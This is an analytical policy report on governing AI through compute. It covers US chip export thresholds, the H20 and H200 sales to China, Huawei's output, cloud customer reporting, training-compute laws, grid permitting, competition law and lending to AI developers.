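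Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 was roughly what the trend predicted. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", a statement that Epoch AI also uses in its estimates. By his account, Anthropic had trained it seven to ten months before V3. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold in a year, $30 million becomes $9 million to $13 million over that time. That is roughly twice what DeepSeek reported, though for a model that Amodei considered better. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his arithmetic holds up fairly well.

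### Why efficiency helps followers more cheaply than leaders

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given result, which lowers the bill for a follower trying to match an existing model. A leader has no fixed target, so it usually spends the same money and gets a better model. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute for a given result, a laboratory with $700 million for its next run can use it to achieve what would have cost $1.4 billion. Axios describes a similar effect in the use of models, where usage is growing faster than the cost of computing is falling, so total spending rises.

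Followers also save money in other ways. They know that a result is possible, they can read published research, and they can train on the output of a leader's model (distillation). Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If such shortcuts replaced a lot of experimentation, followers would spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax seems to spend a larger share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges.

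*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with the 49% yearly improvement in chips per dollar, this cuts the cost of matching an existing model by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A model that costs $700 million to train today would cost $170 million to match after one year, $40 million after two and $9 million after three. Over the same three years, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $700 million to $5.6 billion if it doubled each year, or to $30 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's rate.

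Few companies can pay to train a frontier model first, and cheaper chips or better methods won't add many to the list. Start-ups, mid-sized states and eventually universities will be able to afford to match such a model two or three years later. Isambard-AI would need seven years to complete the reference run with 2025 methods. If methods keep improving at the same rate, by 2028 it could match the result in about four months.

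## Policy leverage over the supply of chips

A government has policy leverage over AI training if it can change who trains which models by acting on a small number of firms, goods or sites. For a good such as a chip, this takes four conditions:

- few companies supply it;
- buyers have no close substitute;
- the government, or the seller on its behalf, can see who is buying;
- the government has jurisdiction over the supplier.

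All four matter. Even if a single company makes every chip of some kind, a government gains no leverage from that unless its laws apply to the company.

### The general argument

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the general case that governments can influence AI through computing power. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

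1. Training the most capable models takes a very large amount of computing power.
2. Computing power comes from physical machines, so a government can find it, measure it and keep it from particular users.
3. A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips, and new competitors need years to enter.
4. Governments can therefore use chips to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it and enforce rules.

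Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can. The paper claims only that governments could use this control, and its authors disagreed about which uses would be desirable.

The first premise holds better for developers at the frontier than for those catching up. Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, so a control that stops a developer from training a frontier model now may delay that developer by only a year or two. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

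The second premise depends on scale. Nobody can hide a gigawatt site, but 20,000 H100s need only about 34 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 146 days. The paper also acknowledges that satellite images can't show what a building's chips are computing.

### From Nvidia back to ASML

The third premise is easiest to test one stage at a time. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

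| Stage | Main suppliers | Close substitute | Visibility of sales | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei and Cambricon in China | several | good for large orders, poor for resale | United States; China for its own firms |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | slower chips from Chinese factories | good | Taiwan, and the US through its technology |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | none in volume | good | South Korea and the US |
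| EUV lithography | ASML | older machines, at higher cost | very good | Netherlands, and partly the US |

Custom chips have weakened the first condition at the design stage. TPUs provided about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a control on Nvidia alone would not have covered any of it. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all need advanced factories and HBM, and they compete for the same supply. As Nvidia's share falls, a government that wants to reach most of the world's AI chips through one or two companies has to target the chip designers' suppliers instead.

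Market shares support this, although the available figures are old. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with 10-nanometre or newer processes, and Samsung had the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. The shortage is better evidence for 2026, because chip designers have been queuing for TSMC's capacity and would be unlikely to do so if another foundry could make the same chips at a similar price.

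The Chinese company CXMT earned 9.5% of the world's revenue from DRAM, ordinary working memory, in the second quarter of 2026. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

The United States has less reason than other countries to mind the shift upstream. The new designers are mostly American too, so it can regulate them directly. It also claims jurisdiction over many goods made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands gain more from the shift, because the companies they host become harder to avoid.

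Upstream controls are also less precise. TSMC can refuse to make chips for a particular designer, but it doesn't know which developer will use the chips it makes for Nvidia. Nvidia and Google know much more about their customers, so a government needs the seller's records to stop one laboratory. It can do more by controlling memory and lithography if it wants to limit a whole country's chip industry.

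### How the thresholds work

The US rules define controlled chips by performance, so they cover TPUs as well as GPUs. The test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, or BIS, is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It uses two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

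performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimetres

The speed used is the chip's peak for dense operations, and if the chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. Because the speed is multiplied by bit length, a designer can't change the result much by quoting a different precision.

A data-centre chip is in the top category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Chips in two lower bands also need a licence for export to China. One band covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and the other covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

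The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Google's TPU v7 performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,800. To get its density below 5.92, Google would have to spread the design over more than 6,200 square millimetres, the area of nearly eight B200 dies.

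Both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so they are restricted regardless of their density. The density test exists to cover smaller chips. Without it, a company could divide an H100 into four parts, each with a TPP of just under 4,000, and sell them together. Each part would still have a density of 19, so the rule restricts it. A designer can stay under the limits only by using much more silicon for the same speed, or by making chips so small that a buyer needs ten or more to match one H100.

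Since January 2026, BIS has used a second pair of thresholds to decide how to treat applications to export chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. It normally refuses applications for chips that reach either threshold.

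| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,400 | 4.0 | case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 3.35 | case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 4.8 | case by case |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,500 × 8 | 20,000 | 4.9 | perhaps case by case |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,600 × 8 | 36,800 | 7.4 | normally refused |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | 19.2 | normally refused |

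Trainium3 is a borderline case. It falls within both limits, but the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and at that time Amazon only rented it out.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit the earlier thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which makes it good for serving models. The thresholds did not cover this strength because TPP does not measure memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 anyway. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

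In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in exchange for 25% of the price, and the January rule followed. An exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers won't wait longer for their chips and that it will ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first pass through America, where the government collects the 25% as a tariff.

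H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

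Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips but did not explain why. The $2.4 billion covers every licensed Hopper-generation chip, so some of it may not come from H200s, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out.

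The same article cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 H200s, which fits the deliveries to the internet companies. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales yet, or the report's unnamed sources may have exaggerated.

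If there were about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, only Beijing was still keeping them out of mainland China. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the American controls. They have as much arithmetic speed as 600,000 H100s, about two thirds of the total computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November, extends licensing to Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, although American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally removes most of the Biden administration's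 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had never enforced, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The rule also tightens controls on foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for its performance, or the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule leaves other designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This closes an important gap. TSMC made most of the processor dies in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, even though American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

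Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both houses agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence act. None of the bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses them, but it can change its own policy, as it did for the H200, and it couldn't override a statute.
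- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The United States would negotiate with its allies first and then apply the controls abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted.

The Commerce Department could satisfy the Chip Security Act with inspections, inventories or location signals from the chip. A location check times the round trip of a signal between a server and the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can also delay the reply of a nearby chip.

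The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

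But the bill has weaknesses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any mechanism. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the first point is sound, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

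Nobody outside government knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The largest figure prosecutors have published is from a single case. In March 2026, they charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At about $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server cost, that would be roughly 60,000 GPUs. The charge is unproven, and the total number smuggled could be several times larger.

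The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Even if that is right, the patterns can't show where the chips were, because a developer could have rented them abroad.

### What Huawei can make

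The performance thresholds stop Nvidia from selling to China but don't prevent Huawei from making its own chips. Controls on memory and lithography do limit Huawei and are probably the main reason its output of computing power is so far below Nvidia's.

In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of HBM with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of memory package. Each of the H100's five memory stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes a second. To stay within the limit, a stack would have to cover 335 square millimetres, several times its actual size. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a modern version. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it, so outsiders can't tell how fast its supply will grow.

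A memory shortage hurts Huawei more than Nvidia, because the Ascend 950DT needs almost nine times as much memory as Rubin for each H100-equivalent of computing power.

Xu Zhijun, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged that demand in China far exceeds supply and that memory and optical parts are also scarce, according to UDN. Huawei therefore sends only small test quantities abroad. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because of a component shortage.

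Even so, Huawei delivers chips in large numbers. It says customers have installed more than 1,000 clusters of its Ascend 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That is about 384,000 chips if each cluster has 384. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Those chips could finish the reference run in about three months using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. But DeepSeek wants them for serving models, and Huawei's weaker software might well keep utilisation below 40%.

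Leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones mostly for serving. Huawei trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on its own Ascend chips, but developers with a choice seem to avoid training on them.

### Do controls slow China down or help Huawei?

Supporters argue that the controls reduce China's computing power. Chinese companies are known to own about 5% of the world's total, which is very little for a country with several strong AI developers and abundant electricity. Huawei's shortages and price increases also suggest that Chinese buyers would buy more chips if they could get them. When BIS restricted rentals abroad in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

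Critics, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sastry and colleagues listed this kind of decoupling as a risk of their approach. Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, and other analysts predict 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

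However, market share is poor evidence for this argument. Suppose China buys 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and 500,000 from domestic makers. If Nvidia leaves and domestic output doesn't change, the domestic share doubles to 100% while China gets half as much computing power. Output is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Huawei makes will nearly double in 2026. But Beijing supported domestic chipmakers before the controls and would probably have continued without them.

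Substitution is less advanced in chipmaking equipment. UDN reports that a start-up backed by Huawei has built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine that uses deep ultraviolet light, the technology before EUV. Analysts expect it to take years to reach ASML's standard in mass production. If it succeeds, the controls will have helped create a competitor to ASML and will be less effective as a result.

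The H200 partly tested Huang's claim that selling American chips to China would hold back Chinese competitors. The US government allowed the sales, but the Chinese government blocked most of the chips, apparently because it valued a secure market for Huawei more than the extra computing power. Relaxing the controls therefore did little to reverse China's shift to domestic chips. The lost sales also did little harm to Nvidia, since $2.4 billion was only about 2% of its revenue that quarter.

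Both sides are probably right, but about different periods. The controls on memory and equipment will very likely keep China short of computing power for the next two or three years. After that, the effect of the controls depends mostly on whether Chinese companies learn to make HBM and advanced lithography machines in volume. The controls give them a strong reason to do so. The case for restricting finished chips such as the H200 is weaker as long as Beijing restricts them too.

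### TPUs outside Google's buildings

For years Google could account for nearly every TPU because the chips never left its own data centres. Now that Google sells TPUs, a government that wants to know where they are needs records from other companies. Those records may be complicated, because the chips' owner, their user and the operator of the building can be three different companies, as in Anthropic's largest lease. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips. For TPUs, it would have to list the site and its operator as well as the owner.

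TPUs should still be easier to track than Nvidia's GPUs. Google and Broadcom sell them in very large orders to a few well-known customers, while GPUs also pass through server makers, resellers and dozens of small clouds. A diverted TPU is also less useful than a diverted GPU, because it needs Google's network design and software, and few engineers outside the large laboratories know how to program it. These advantages will shrink if TPUs become a common product with a second-hand market. Wider use would make TPUs easier to resell, which would make them better collateral for lenders and more attractive to smugglers.

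Location checks could also become more complicated. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is for Nvidia's own processors. If the Chip Security Act passes and applies to all chips that BIS controls, Google, Amazon and AMD will each need their own mechanism, and inspectors will have to trust four systems instead of one.

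## Policy leverage over owners, clouds, power and finance

Export controls mostly apply before a chip reaches its buyer. Once the chip is running, a government has to act on whoever owns it, houses it, powers it, lends money against it or trains models on it, and these can all be different companies. How well that works depends on the developer. Google owns its chips and the cloud they run in, while Anthropic rents and leases computing capacity from several suppliers. SpaceXAI owns GPUs, trains on some of them and rents others to Anthropic and Google.

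### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks against money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. A cloud company would identify customers who rent enough chips for frontier training, record how much computing they use, check what those customers tell the government, and cut off any who break the rules.

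Measuring use is the easy part, because cloud companies already do it for billing. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 86 million chip-hours, it can do at most 3.1×10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the total is 1.2×10^26, which is enough to ask whether the customer has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Heim and colleagues write that a 10^26 FLOP run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but based on the chip's published speed, about 38,000 would be enough. Providers would therefore have to watch somewhat smaller customers than the paper suggests.

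It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. According to the paper, a frontier run would probably look like tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. In one study, software using only such technical data identified ten kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator. Reinforcement learning probably makes training harder to identify, because it looks much like serving users. The provider would know how much computing the customer used in total, but not how much went into one model.

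A developer could also split a run between providers so that none of them sees the whole. Two providers are enough to hide a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP from a 10^26 threshold, and Anthropic rents from six. Heim and colleagues consider splitting impractical because a new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so hiding it would take more than ten providers, but that applies only to a run ten times the size of the threshold. They propose that providers report each customer's computing speed as well as its total use, and share information with one another.

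The United States began to build such a system and then stopped. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American developers to report their large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the Commerce rule as a proposal.

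The BIS rule of November 2026 brings back customer checks for a different purpose. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance used in export controls. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That is about 300 GB200s, or just over four racks.

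A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, so a threshold of that size covers far more than frontier training. *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that sites sharing a workload count as one. A Chinese company therefore couldn't train one model across 20,000 H100s rented at 27 separate sites, each just below the limit.

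The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip supplier must ask a foreign data centre about its customers. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

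The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says the rules have covered such rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

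Even if the rule stands, it is meant to find Chinese customers. The law firms' summaries mention no duty to report an American developer's training runs.

If Congress did create one, it would work best on Anthropic, because a regulator could compare Anthropic's reports with bills from the cloud companies it rents from. Not all of those companies are neutral. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have a strong incentive to collude on false reports. Lambda, one of the smaller clouds that Anthropic rents from, would be a better source for checking Anthropic's reports.

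At Google, the same duty would have one part of the company report on another. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny in such cases, with whistleblower schemes and perhaps direct inspections. SpaceXAI would also report on itself, but it would be an independent source on Anthropic and on whatever Google runs in SpaceXAI's buildings. As a competitor, it has little reason to hide anything for them, though the duty would give it an excuse to study its rivals' training.

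Leased chips need separate treatment. The company that will own Anthropic's Broadcom-built TPUs exists to collect lease payments and has no reason to monitor what the chips do. Unless the law makes the data center's operator responsible for reporting, Anthropic will become more like Google as it moves from renting to leasing.

### Training-compute thresholds

Other laws apply to the developer directly, whoever owns the chips. The three main ones use training compute to decide which models they cover.

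| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
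| New York's RAISE Act | the same compute and revenue thresholds, after amendments | similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |

At $2 per H100-hour, a training run at the EU's compute threshold costs about $14 million, and one at California's costs about $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 are far above the EU's threshold, and Google's largest Gemini models almost certainly are too.

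California also counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but if Anthropic's chief architect is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 were still below it. Those models would not be "frontier models" under California's law, although some of them advanced the frontier. One larger model, such as Mythos or Fable, would be enough to bring Anthropic under the law as a company. Anthropic would still have no legal duty to publish a report on each of its smaller models, though it does so anyway.

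These laws apply regardless of who owns the hardware, but they depend on the developer's own figures. Outsiders who estimate training compute from test scores can be off by a factor of five, which is far too much to tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. Records held by the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic could settle many such cases. For Google, outside companies have equivalent records only for the capacity it rents from SpaceX.

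### Power and the grid

A large data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators, so the authorities that grant connections and permits can delay it. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to customers and approve power plants. Most of Texas has a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and largely outside FERC's authority.

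Texas has shown how quickly a state can act. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power for data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more. Abbott halted environmental permits in September. The state began issuing permits again in November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December.

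Electrical capacity is a fairly good guide to whether a site could train a frontier model. A 75-megawatt site can run about 26,000 GB200s, which would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days. A 20-megawatt site would need almost six months. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to standardise grid connections for users of 20 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. A rule with that threshold would cover nearly every new site that could finish such a run in reasonable time. But it would also cover crypto mines and ordinary cloud storage, and would not affect sites that already have power.

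The Texas audit could become a useful record because developers have to disclose who owns and controls each project and how much power it will use. But the disclosures listed in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) don't include tenants, so a site built for Anthropic could appear under its landlord's name alone. Projects that generate all their own power without connecting to ERCOT may also fall outside the audit, which gives developers another reason to buy gas turbines.

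The pause probably affects much less computing than the size of the queue suggests. By August, developers had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier of projects. The chairman of the state's utility commission has said much of the requested load will never arrive.

FERC is trying to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 it gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. It asked for faster studies, clearer costs and new services for customers that can cut demand when the grid is short of power. According to Foley & Lardner, the orders don't themselves change any operator's terms.

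FERC's later decisions show how divided authority is. PJM, which runs the grid in Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). New lines and power plants would still take time to build after the review.

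None of these measures regulates what developers do with AI. A state could make a grid connection conditional on disclosing the tenant, but it would have the most leverage over companies with few sites. Google has data centres in many states and countries, so it can usually build elsewhere. Anthropic depends on its partners' sites, and its own building programme was to start in Texas and New York. SpaceXAI has most of its chips at two sites near Memphis, in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is not one of the six operators that FERC addressed. Local officials who issue permits for gas generators probably have more influence over SpaceXAI than FERC does.

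### Competition law

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had used the agency's legal powers to get documents on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to shares or revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's other deals. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that these terms would make it expensive for the developers to switch, give the cloud companies sensitive information and leave other developers short of chips and engineers. The report didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

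A competition agency can challenge a merger or an exclusive contract, or ask a court to keep information from a customer's orders away from the supplier's own AI team. All of these tools fit Anthropic's deals. The report's concern about switching suppliers looks weaker now that Anthropic has so many, but Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that suppliers could learn about its plans.

Google's advantage is mostly internal. It can give its own laboratory TPUs at cost and charge Anthropic more, and there is no partnership for an agency to challenge. The agency would have to prove that Google was abusing a monopoly, which takes years. SpaceXAI's use of its own chips is also internal, but an agency could examine its contracts if SpaceXAI threatened to cut off a rival's computing power to gain an advantage.

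Action against the partnerships could also hurt the developers it is meant to protect. In its search monopoly case against Google, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's backing would harm it, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Google's money makes Anthropic less independent but has also helped it become a serious competitor to Google.

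### Financial supervision

Central banks have started to worry about the debt behind AI. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed externally, mostly through debt. If investors lost confidence in AI, losses could spread to lenders. The tools supervisors use to protect financial stability also affect who can get chips.

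One of these tools is the amount of their shareholders' money, or capital, that banks must put behind each loan. A typical minimum for a company loan is 8%. Suppose a supervisor doubled that for loans against chips, and that capital costs a bank 7 percentage points more than borrowed money:

extra interest = 8% × 7 percentage points ≈ 0.56 percentage points

Based on the earlier figures, that would add only 1 or 2 cents to the cost of a useful hour on a TPU v7, but it could reduce how much banks are willing to lend.

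International rules also cap what one bank can lend to a single group of borrowers at 25% of its core capital. A bank with $200 billion of core capital could therefore lend a group up to $50 billion. The cap would not have stopped the $63 billion financing of Anthropic's TPUs, because several lenders shared it. Bank capital rules don't apply to funds run by firms such as Blackstone and Apollo, which provide much of the riskiest debt.

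Lenders may be more useful to a government as a source of information. They have to know who owns the chips, who pays the rent and where the racks are, because repayment depends on all three. Their loan documents cover leased clusters, which a cloud company's records may not. BIS's November rule already gives lenders a reason to ask about end users, and Katten advises anyone financing data centres abroad to check whether the data centres' customers include restricted companies.

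Stricter lending rules would affect Google least, because it can pay for most of its chips from its own income. They would affect Anthropic most, because it relies on others' borrowing for much of its planned capacity. SpaceXAI also leases chips bought with debt, but SpaceX has income from other businesses.

### Public computing

A government can also buy or rent computing power and give it to researchers and small developers. SB 53, for example, sets up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, although the state still has to fund it. A government that allocates computing power can attach conditions, such as running safety tests or publishing results.

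In 2023, a federal task force proposed $430 million a year for American academics. A year of that funding would pay for the research computing behind 7 to 17 models like DeepSeek-V3, at the $25 million to $60 million per model estimated earlier. This could give several new teams a chance to catch up with where the frontier was a few months or years before, but it would do little to help them reach the current frontier.

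A public programme doesn't require any particular pattern of chip ownership, but the government needs someone to sell it chips. While chips are scarce, each one the programme buys is unavailable to other buyers. Renting from Google or SpaceXAI would be quicker than building, but it would make the programme depend on the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

### The levers on three developers

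| Lever | Google | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reporting | reports on itself | its landlords report, though some are investors | reports on itself and on its tenants |
| Training thresholds | apply directly; no landlord to check most figures | apply directly, but perhaps not to every Claude model | apply directly; no landlord to check figures for its own sites |
| Grid connections and permits | weak, because it has many sites | act through its partners' sites | strong locally, because it has two main sites |
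| Competition law | difficult to apply inside one company | applies to deals with its investors | applies to its contracts with rivals |
| Lending rules | weak | strong | moderate |
| Public computing | no restraint; could be a supplier | no restraint; competes for the same chips | no restraint; could be a supplier |

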